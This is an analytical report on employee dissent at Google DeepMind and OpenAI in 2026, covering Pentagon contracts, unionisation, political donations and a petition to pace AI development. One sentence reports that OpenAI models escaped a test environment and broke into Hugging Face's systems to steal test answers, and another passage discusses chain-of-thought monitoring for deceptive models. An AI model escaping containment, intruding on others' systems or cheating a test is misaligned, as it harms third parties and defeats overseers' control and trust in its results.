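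The fullest account of the opposition inside Google is *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the Gemini models. He is a party to the dispute, since he ran a campaign that failed and then resigned. He quotes his own messages and published documents, but he describes private conversations only in outline and warns readers that they cannot check those parts. Press reports support his account of the main events, but some of his conclusions about what executives did or didn't do are guesses.

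### One ally instead of many signatures

Turner's campaign began with a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026 the department's officers shot and killed two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the department's immigration agency through other companies, and he wanted Google to stop. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he thought sit-ins, strikes and even a mass resignation of engineers would also fail. He judged that Google "would not care about 100 random research engineers quitting", but that it might care about ten who were very hard to replace.

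Turner then narrowed the ten down to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and thirtieth employee. Dean jointly led the Gemini project and had publicly criticised the immigration agency. Turner believed that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to listen if Dean told him he would leave.

Turner also wanted a small coalition because management could break up a larger one. If ten senior researchers threaten to resign together, management can offer the most senior ones a retention bonus (Turner imagines $15 million) and wait for a few to accept. The others no longer know who is still committed, conclude that leaving alone would achieve nothing, and stay. OpenAI's staff avoided this problem in 2023 because hundreds of them signed their letter within hours and Microsoft had promised everyone a job. Turner had neither advantage, so he looked for someone whose departure would be enough by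 itself. The whole plan then depended on whether a man he didn't know was willing to leave.

In early February Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested that he email Pichai, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. None of them replied. Turner asked Dean for a lunch meeting, and Dean agreed to one several weeks later. Before it took place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and Turner's main aim became stopping Google from accepting the terms Anthropic had refused.

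Turner also looked for help outside the company. At a conference in Paris on 25 February, he approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. Russell said from the stage that his association would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic's right to refuse. According to Turner, the association never held the poll or issued a statement, and one of its officials gave him shifting reasons, starting with a lack of time.

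### The petition and the amicus brief

On 26 February Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel, arguing that "lawful" uses could include mass AI analysis of Americans' data and building autonomous weapons. More than 125 colleagues responded with a heart symbol. He understood that Google discouraged organising through its large channels, so he wrote privately to those who had responded. Within a day or two, about 250 staff in DeepMind and Google's research division had signed a petition.

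They addressed it to Dean and asked him to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed red lines like Anthropic's. Turner wanted Dean to feel both responsible and supported. A footnote recorded that many signatories also opposed warrantless surveillance of people in other countries, but had left that objection out to improve their chances. Turner later regretted the omission, because they had given up part of what they wanted before anyone asked them to.

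When Anthropic sued the government in early March, a nonprofit called Protect Democracy organised an amicus brief, which outsiders file to inform a court. In the brief, AI professionals at competing companies supported Anthropic's technical and policy concerns. Turner recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from DeepMind and also asked Dean, who signed. Dean's signature drew attention because he was a senior executive at a company that had kept silent. Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos proposing that the company file its own brief. Google didn't file one, although Microsoft did.

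The brief had some effect on the Pentagon. On 18 March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven after staff protests. A former official told the newspaper that the Google signatures on the brief had added to this worry, and that some in the administration feared the company would agree to a deal and then back out. Turner's inference that his recruiting made the Pentagon more hesitant is reasonable, because he had brought in Dean and nearly half of the DeepMind group. But the evidence is an anonymous description of officials' mood, and it doesn't show that the brief delayed the contract.

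The reluctance could also have worked against the staff. A customer that fears a supplier will back out can go elsewhere or insist on terms that leave the supplier less room to interfere. The Pentagon wanted permissive terms from every AI company, so Google's history may not explain the contract it signed. Still, a record of giving in to employees would have been another reason for officials to refuse Google a veto.

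### Managers' assurances and the lunch with Dean

Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry, because Google's leaders shared his concerns and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would. Google had given immigration officials a student protester's account data without being forced to, it held many government contracts, and it had already removed the firm prohibitions from its AI Principles. It also faced antitrust cases, which gave the administration another way to hurt it. As far as Turner could tell, the memo persuaded none of the managers who read it.

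His prediction was right. It isn't clear whether the managers were passing on what they had heard, guessing, or trying to calm him down. Whatever they intended, the assurances would have weakened the opposition, because anyone who believed them had no reason to threaten to resign until the contract was signed.

Turner met Dean on 17 March. Several other senior employees had signalled they would take a stand if Dean did. Turner proposed that Dean head a new body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner discloses nothing else about the conversation. Turner believed that the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that Dean had signed in 2018 already obliged him to leave if Google agreed to the contract.

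Turner concludes that Dean never threatened to leave, though he calls this a guess in a shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He infers this from the contract, which he thinks would have contained at least some binding limits if Dean had made the threat.

This is weak evidence, because it assumes that the threat would have worked. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms he wanted. Google could then have satisfied Dean only by giving up the contract, and it might have feared government retaliation more than losing him. In that case the contract would look the same whether or not Dean had threatened to leave. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep Dean before he left in August to found a start-up, which is better evidence that Google valued him highly, but it doesn't show that Google would have defied the Pentagon for him.

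### The 25-page proposal

Turner had prepared in case Dean agreed. He imagined Dean telling Pichai that he couldn't stay if Google signed, and Pichai asking what it would take to keep him. Turner thought that if Dean answered only "don't sign a bad deal", Google would probably produce a bad deal with better wording. So he took holiday and wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules. He later published a version for any company, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026).

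The proposal sets two limits. First, the company's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable person makes an independent judgment about each attack. A system that recommends targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them would fail this standard, even if an officer approved every one. Defences against incoming missiles are exempt. Second, the AI could not be used to turn bulk data into profiles of people who are not already being individually investigated. This limit covers data bought from brokers and, unlike OpenAI's amended contract, gives foreigners some protection.

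A review body would check government contracts against these limits:

- The chief scientist appoints seven members. Four come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or serve government customers (Google Cloud, in the original), and one from a field such as the law of armed conflict.
- Contracts that might involve targeting or profiling wait for a review, which takes up to ten business days. The body can extend this once, by at most ten more. Other contracts go ahead and get a review afterwards.
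- The body cannot block a contract. If it finds that one breaks the limits, only the chief scientist or the chief executive can decide to proceed, and must explain why in writing.
- Once a year, the body tells all AI staff how many times leaders have overridden its findings.
- Managers can abolish the body, but they must give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any findings still unresolved.

Turner included several of these provisions to make the proposal acceptable to its opponents. Google Cloud would have had two seats and a guarantee of short delays, and its members would have had to recuse themselves only from reviews of their own teams' deals. Turner also included some terms he expected to lose in negotiation, such as the body's right to send a finding to the board of directors.

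Another provision would let employees ask whether the project they are working on complies with the limits. If the body had found that it didn't and leaders had overridden the finding, the company could not require those employees to keep working on it. This partly addresses the complaint in Microsoft's HoloLens letter about engineers who don't know what they are building.

Enforcement would still be weak, because the body could only advise, except for a say over changes to the tools that monitor customers. Its annual count of overrides would go to employees. The company's lawyers would attend its meetings to make its deliberations legally privileged, and so very hard for someone suing the company to obtain. Turner presents this as a benefit to the company, and he probably needed such benefits to get the idea considered. But the main penalty for ignoring the body would then be embarrassment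 in front of staff, and Google had spent years restricting the places where staff could express their displeasure.

The proposal has stricter rules on where a model runs. On networks the company cannot monitor, it allows only limited models for tasks such as translation or logistics. A general-purpose Gemini model on an isolated classified network would break this rule, so Google would have had to persuade the Pentagon to accept monitoring or turn the contract down. Turner expected the Pentagon to refuse monitoring. He thought Google might have formed a common front with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had shown independence earlier, but OpenAI had already signed by the time he finished writing.

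On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, mentioning that a specialist in military law had called it "actually pretty good". Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't respond at first, but one later referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner pointed out that a Pentagon memo from January gave AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use" terms. He offered to fly to London to answer questions, and heard nothing more.

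Turner accepts that there may have been a legitimate reason. Hassabis may have delegated a long document to the staff responsible for it, expecting them to read it. But nobody rejected the proposal, so Turner never received an objection he could answer or a decision he could appeal.

### The April letter and the contract's terms

In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. They wrote that this was the only way to guarantee that Google wouldn't become associated with inhumane or extremely harmful uses of AI. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed under their own names, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

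This demand was much broader than the red lines in the February petition, since it would have ruled out classified translation as well as targeting. But staff could have checked Google's compliance more easily, because a company knows whether it sells to classified customers but may never learn what they do with a model. Turner thought the demand drew the line in the wrong place, but he signed because he preferred that to having no line.

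The letter had far fewer signatures than the one against Maven and much less time to have an effect, since it circulated just before the new deal became public. Turner learned of the deal at 11.45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal. He says Google never announced it internally.

Google has not published the contract. The wording in the Google column below comes from a news report that Turner quotes. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of BBC reporting, describes the permitted uses and limits in the same way. The OpenAI column uses the extracts that OpenAI released.

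| Subject | OpenAI, after its March amendment | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
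| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps control of them | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

Turner considers Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's, mainly because "should not" doesn't create an obligation. Contract drafters usually write "shall" or "must" when they intend one, so his reading is plausible. A lawyer for Google could reply that the sentence begins "the parties agree", which suggests it was meant to have some effect. It is also unclear whether the words about human oversight at the end of the sentence apply only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If they apply to both, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance as long as someone supervised it.

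Google's clause on weapons covers more than OpenAI's but seems to have less legal force. It calls for human oversight of any autonomous weapon, explicitly including target selection, while OpenAI's limit applies only where another rule already requires human control.

The companies differ more in what they can do about a breach. OpenAI says it keeps its own filters and could end the contract. Google has agreed to help change its filters on request, and its contract gives it no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. On the reported terms, Google seems to have no way to stop a use it objects to if the Pentagon's lawyers consider it legal. Turner made much the same complaint on X, where he wrote that he had spent two months "trying to prevent this", as Fortune (2026) reported.

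### How Google defended the deal

Google's managers told staff that giving the government "API access" to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. These requests normally go to the provider, which can scan them for misuse.

Turner doubts that this happens in classified work, because a commander would be unlikely to send mission details to Google's ordinary servers. He guesses that Google installs the model inside a secure military network with no connection to the company. If so, the phrase "API access" is accurate but not very reassuring. He also raises a safety problem unrelated to weapons. One of the best ways to detect a model that is deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He argues that an isolated military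 network would by default have nobody trained to do this.

Fortune reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's, so Google could fairly call its terms standard. But the Pentagon had made them standard by demanding the same terms from everyone and punishing Anthropic, which refused. Their wide acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the terms are responsible.

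In an interview after Google removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions from its AI Principles, Hassabis repeated the geopolitical case for working with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the basic test had always been whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

Turner objects that a commitment to decide each case when it comes up isn't a principle. He also argues that Google can't weigh benefits against harms without knowing what the Pentagon is using Gemini for, and a classified contract for any lawful purpose doesn't give it that information. Google could estimate the benefits and harms of military AI as a whole before signing, but it couldn't assess individual uses afterwards.

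Hassabis has a different argument for why people with his concerns should stay. After selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, he spent years trying to give it a partly independent legal structure, but Pichai refused. He later told a biographer that a board overseeing DeepMind would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that rules written years in advance would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He decided it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and be "at the table" when they made decisions about safety.

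The dismissal of Sam Altman gives this argument some support, because OpenAI's board had every formal power it needed and still lost control of the company within five days. Turner replies that an executive involved in such decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but also owns shares in the company, is friends with the people he would have to oppose, and has nobody monitoring him. He adds that the classified contract, which he considers the clearest test Gemini's leaders may ever face, contained no binding concession to the staff who objected.

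Turner acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Private influence is hard to rely on because employees can't tell an executive who has quietly improved a contract from one who has achieved nothing. Executives also need to keep their positions to have this influence. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that in August Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of DeepMind and became its chairman.

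### The drone contest that Google left

The best evidence for Google's internal safeguards comes from another military project. In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Its entry was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February the company told the government it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg News, in a report that Turner quotes, saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

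It isn't clear from the records who objected, and Google may also really have been short of staff. But if the review did lead to the withdrawal, it achieved something that hundreds of signatures in April did not. Several features of the contest would have made this easier.

The organisers had asked for drone swarms, so the reviewers knew what the technology was for and did not have to predict how a customer might use a general-purpose model. Google also had little to lose by withdrawing. The whole prize was tiny compared with its revenue, and the company could blame a shortage of resources without accusing the Pentagon of anything. It withdrew two weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, when refusing military work did not yet look so dangerous.

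The classified contract had none of these features. It allowed use for any lawful purpose, included a sentence stating that the system should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight, and did not mention drones. Turner argues that such contracts also prevent later reviews, because the Pentagon won't notify Google each time it finds a new use for Gemini. Officers who want a model to help direct a swarm can try the one they already have, without sending Google a proposal to evaluate.

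Internal review can be effective when a company must submit a defined project to it, as with Dragonfly's privacy reviewers. But Google's contract with the Pentagon moved decisions about individual uses from Google to the Pentagon.

### Resignations from DeepMind

Turner found he could no longer work after Google signed, and he left on 9 June without another job. When he published his essay, the only other person he knew of who had resigned over the deal was René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, who said that management had "lost its moral compass".

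More resignations became public in October. The BBC spoke to several technology workers who had recently left DeepMind or were leaving (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined in 2023 to work on AI for managing electricity grids. She began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became known, using a combination of sick leave and holiday (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). In her resignation letter she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

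Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who left the same month, had already criticised the idea that trust in executives can replace governance. 王 reports that he told the BBC Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified military settings, and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its models. Some of those leaving feared that AI would speed up target selection until human oversight meant very little, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* (2026).

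Google told the BBC that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes its AI Principles. It also said it has safe channels for staff to raise concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Liguori said people at Google feared reprisals and felt watched. Both accounts could be true if staff don't trust those channels and policies.

There is no sign that the resignations have affected the contract. A handful of departures over six months would not stop the work at a company of Google's size, and Liguori had been hired for a project unrelated to the military. The departures may have done more harm to the staff opposition than to Google. Turner had organised the petition to Dean and recruited almost half of DeepMind's signatories to the amicus brief, and Kirsch had set out the case against relying on executives' judgment. Hirschman predicted this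 kind of loss when an organisation's most committed critics leave, although Turner and Kirsch both reached a much larger audience from outside the company.

### The attempt to unionise

Other staff stayed and organised. On 5 May, a week after news of the contract, DeepMind workers in Britain asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the workers wanted to stop Israel and the American military from using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). They also wanted Google to restore its pledge against weapons and create an independent ethics body, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*.

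The Next Web wrote that the workers had voted 98% in favour of unionising. According to Fortune (2026), Google pointed out that its general staff had held no vote, so the figure probably describes people who already belonged to a union. It measures their determination well, but not support across the laboratory.

The organisers raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. This gave them leverage that petitions lack. Turner had looked for one person whom Google couldn't do without, whereas a research strike relies on many people who are individually replaceable and lets them withhold their work without resigning. One employee told Fortune that the union might help DeepMind's and Google's leaders "grow a spine".

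Employers in Britain can recognise a union voluntarily. Google declined to do so on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). When an employer refuses, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles recognition disputes. The committee checks whether the union has enough support and, if the two sides disagree, decides which workers the union would negotiate for (the bargaining unit). It can then order a ballot, and the employer must by law respect the result.

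Each stage takes time and gives the parties something to dispute. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, are going through the same procedure. They and their employer could not agree on how to treat managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to rule by 20 November on which staff the unit would cover, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). That ruling would not decide whether the workers get a union.

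The talks at DeepMind failed. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had sent the matter to its personnel department, which treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the two unions applied to the committee on 12 November. A Google DeepMind spokesman said the company had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

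Google had meanwhile agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including its King's Cross office in London. The agreement followed a new law giving unions a right of access to workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). A legal right to meet organisers at work could be valuable to staff who had lost many of their internal forums, whichever union used it first.

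Even if the unions clearly won the ballot, Google wouldn't have to discuss its work for the Pentagon. Compulsory recognition in Britain covers bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, the three subjects Google named when it turned down the unions' request. If Google refused to negotiate about its customers, the unions would have to rely on the threat of disruption to change its mind.

One demand is closer to ordinary employment terms. The organisers want staff to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that lets armies automate killing, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). If Google wrote this into individual employment contracts, an employee could ask a court or tribunal to uphold it. That would be stronger enforcement than anything staff won over Maven or OpenAI's contract, but it would protect only the person refusing. Google could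 still give the work to someone else or move it to an office outside Britain.

Estimates of how many workers are involved range from about 1,000 to 1,200. The lower figure is from Bot Mutiny and covers workers in product-focused roles. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the workers would vote soon and that the unions would win if more people voted yes than no. The organisers hope more than half the office will take part.

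## OpenAI's president withholds a political donation, 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised $50 million of their own money to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes stricter regulation of AI. They paid half of it in 2025. After months of complaints from some OpenAI employees, Brockman told staff in June 2026 that he had no plans to give more.

### What the money was for

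Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it started in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that it planned to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. The network says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation. In 2025 it spent $10 million on a campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

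Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. The group spent about $8.2 million opposing his run for Congress, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Groups that favour regulation spent more than $19 million supporting him, but he narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

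Some of OpenAI's safety researchers wanted laws like the RAISE Act, but the company's president was helping to fund a campaign against the man who wrote it. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation.

### The May meeting and the company's statement

Some staff complained in February 2026. That month, Leading the Future told The New York Times that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the money had still not arrived by the end of June.

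In May, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* draws on one of those employees' account of the tense meeting. Staff were also unhappy with some of OpenAI's own lobbying, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, the company had dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one. The timing doesn't prove that staff caused the switch, but if they did, they had more effect on OpenAI's own conduct there than in the dispute over the donation.

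On 1 June the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had previewed it to employees. OpenAI said that it had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". Employees were free to donate in a personal capacity, as the Brockmans had. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", the company added. It also criticised astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one.

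The statement pleased some of the people who had asked for it. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said staff could now show it to people working in Congress. But the statement left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. OpenAI says Lehane was consulted at the start and is not currently involved.

On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group inside the network, told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had provided any money. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* reports that federal records list $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, which supports the denials as far as the super PAC is concerned. Leamer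 may have thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, but that would still support the employees' complaint, because they were worried that outsiders would make the same connection.

Staff kept arguing about the donation on the company's Slack for ten days after the statement, and at least one warned that researchers might leave for Anthropic. On 11 June Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife, who had given $25 million, "have no plans to donate more at this time".

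He did not announce this publicly. In mid-July Fearn still described the $25 million as half of a $50 million commitment. The public learned of the change when The New York Times published parts of the message on 30 September, almost sixteen weeks after staff had read it.

### Why Brockman stopped

Brockman's message is good evidence that staff influenced his decision, because he was writing to employees, apologised for the effect on them, and gave the decision in the same passage. Lovely's headline makes the stronger claim that employees "forced" him to back down.

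That is harder to accept because Brockman had already missed the 31 March deadline for the second $25 million before the May meeting and the argument on Slack. He may have been responding to the complaints in February, or hesitating for reasons of his own. By one account, staff pressure was part of the decision, but he already had doubts about the campaign against Bores. This fits a May interview in which he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending. The payment could also have been late for some ordinary reason, and the argument in June might then have led him to withhold it.

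People outside the company were pressing him too. The Brockmans had given another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and a boycott campaign called QuitGPT was urging customers to cancel ChatGPT. The campaign said it had 700,000 pledges in mid-June, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), though some of those who pledged may not have cancelled. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that wants tighter regulation, attributed the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. The group had an interest in presenting it as a victory, but its explanation is plausible.

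Some of the opposition came too late to explain the decision. In a September letter, about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party's leaders to reject Leading the Future's money (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The letter may have made it harder for Brockman to change his mind again.

Most likely, Brockman was already wavering and staff objections pushed him to withhold the donation. He could also do this without OpenAI breaking a contract, losing a customer or offending the Pentagon, and he would keep $25 million.

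### What the promise was worth

Whether this case meets the test of conduct depends on whether the test applies to OpenAI or to Brockman. OpenAI did not fund Leading the Future before or after the dispute. Brockman did change course, withholding money that the group had told reporters to expect.

Nobody can enforce the change. "No plans" describes an intention, and "at this time" allows for that intention to change. Staff have no right to control how Brockman spends his money. OpenAI might have restricted political gifts by senior executives, but ten days earlier it had publicly committed to leaving such decisions to individuals. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the reputational risk when an executive's personal politics overlap with the company's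 interests. A board policy on this would have been closer to a binding change than Brockman's message was.

The decision had lasted more than four months by late October, when 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting, treated the second $25 million as withdrawn. Those months covered most of the campaign for the November midterms, for which Leading the Future had wanted the money, but they are little evidence of what OpenAI's president will do in the next election.

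The group also had plenty of money without Brockman's donation. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million, twice what the Brockmans paid. In late October the network still had $34 million in cash and had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. That cash exceeded the missing donation, so a lack of money probably wasn't what held the network back. Outside observers thought it had underestimated how much voters disliked AI companies and their data centres. There is little sign that staff influenced the super PAC's actions, although they did change what Brockman did with his money.

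### Donations to the other side

Some employees responded to Brockman's donation with their own. By mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of it. Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each, and the group said at least three more employees would appear in later filings. Wolfe had publicly welcomed the company's statement in June, but it evidently did not settle the matter for him.

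Cerón Uribe said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. He also gave $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other congressional candidates, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, note that these donations put OpenAI's biggest staff donors on the same side as their main competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, another network that favours regulation.

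The seven employees gave less than a hundredth of the Brockmans' $25 million. The Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, against $75.8 million for Leading the Future's main super PAC. More than nine-tenths of the staff money came from one person, so the total is a poor guide to how many employees felt strongly. The donors' names may have helped more than their money, because a candidate can tell voters that people who build AI want it regulated.

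Dissent through political donations doesn't depend on leverage over managers. The donors withheld nothing from OpenAI and made no demands of it. They were trying to elect people who would pass laws, which can be enforced from outside the company in a way that an executive's promise can't. This route is slow and unreliable. Bores lost his race even though outside spending for him was more than twice the outside spending against him. But OpenAI could hardly object to the donations, because its statement separating the company from Brockman's politics gave the same freedom to everyone who worked for him.

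### The July petition

A much larger group of employees appealed directly to the government on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. By 2 August the number had grown to 1,324.

The signatories worried that AI systems would soon take over the work of developing better AI, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test.

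The headline of Washenko (2026), *AI Company Employees Petition US Government For Regulation*, makes the request sound firmer than it was. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause, a licence or any specific rule. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause but wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party able to verify that everyone had done so.

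The broad wording helped attract signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised the organisers for avoiding the word "pause" and not stating the full scale of the danger, so that people with different views could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the result was "softpedaling". Turner's petition at Google had made a similar compromise by leaving out surveillance of foreigners.

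The petition is a doubtful example of dissent, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it and both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The clearest disagreement was at Meta, whose chief scientist signed the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

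Management's approval probably made signing safer. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports an early count of 350 signatories at OpenAI and a later total of 394. That is about four times as many as had signed the letter on military AI in February, but still only 3 or 4% of the company. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, the share was nearly 10%.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signatories included people who could slow down their own companies: "They could just stop." According to the petition, competition punishes any company or country that slows down alone. That defence is reasonable for an engineer, who controls very little, but weaker for a chief executive, who could publish more about the company's progress or spend more on safety without waiting for a treaty. Other critics suspected established companies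 of seeking rules that would keep out new competitors, and the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait.

Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, and Congressman Ted Lieu linked the petition to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". The Trump administration had previously argued that international governance of AI would hold America back against China. By October it had obtained a voluntary safety agreement from six technology executives, including Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. According to 鉅亨網, they promised to work with independent auditors and to stop AI tools from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. Those promises address the Hugging Face incident more than the petition, since they create no international means of slowing development. Yildirim reported that OpenAI was also backing two bipartisan bills that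 would require independent audits.

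## Exit agreements, dismissals and the law: what protects staff who object

The OpenAI employees who funded political opponents of the company's president in 2026 did so under their own names. People who left the company before May 2024 had more reason to be careful, because they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs to keep) in stages over several years. The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave one departing employee, which later leaked, put new conditions on equity the person had already earned:

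1. The leaver had 60 days to sign a general release, and had to sign it to keep any vested equity.
2. By signing, the leaver promised not to make disparaging statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date.
3. The leaver also had to keep the terms secret, and so could not explain why they were saying nothing.
4. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Most disputes would go to private arbitration instead of a public court.

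Departing employees who signed the exit agreement could still give information to a government agency or join colleagues in collective action that labour law protects. But they gave up any money an agency might win on their behalf, along with existing claims over whistleblowing or retaliation. In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards for tips, to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged people from reporting to regulators.

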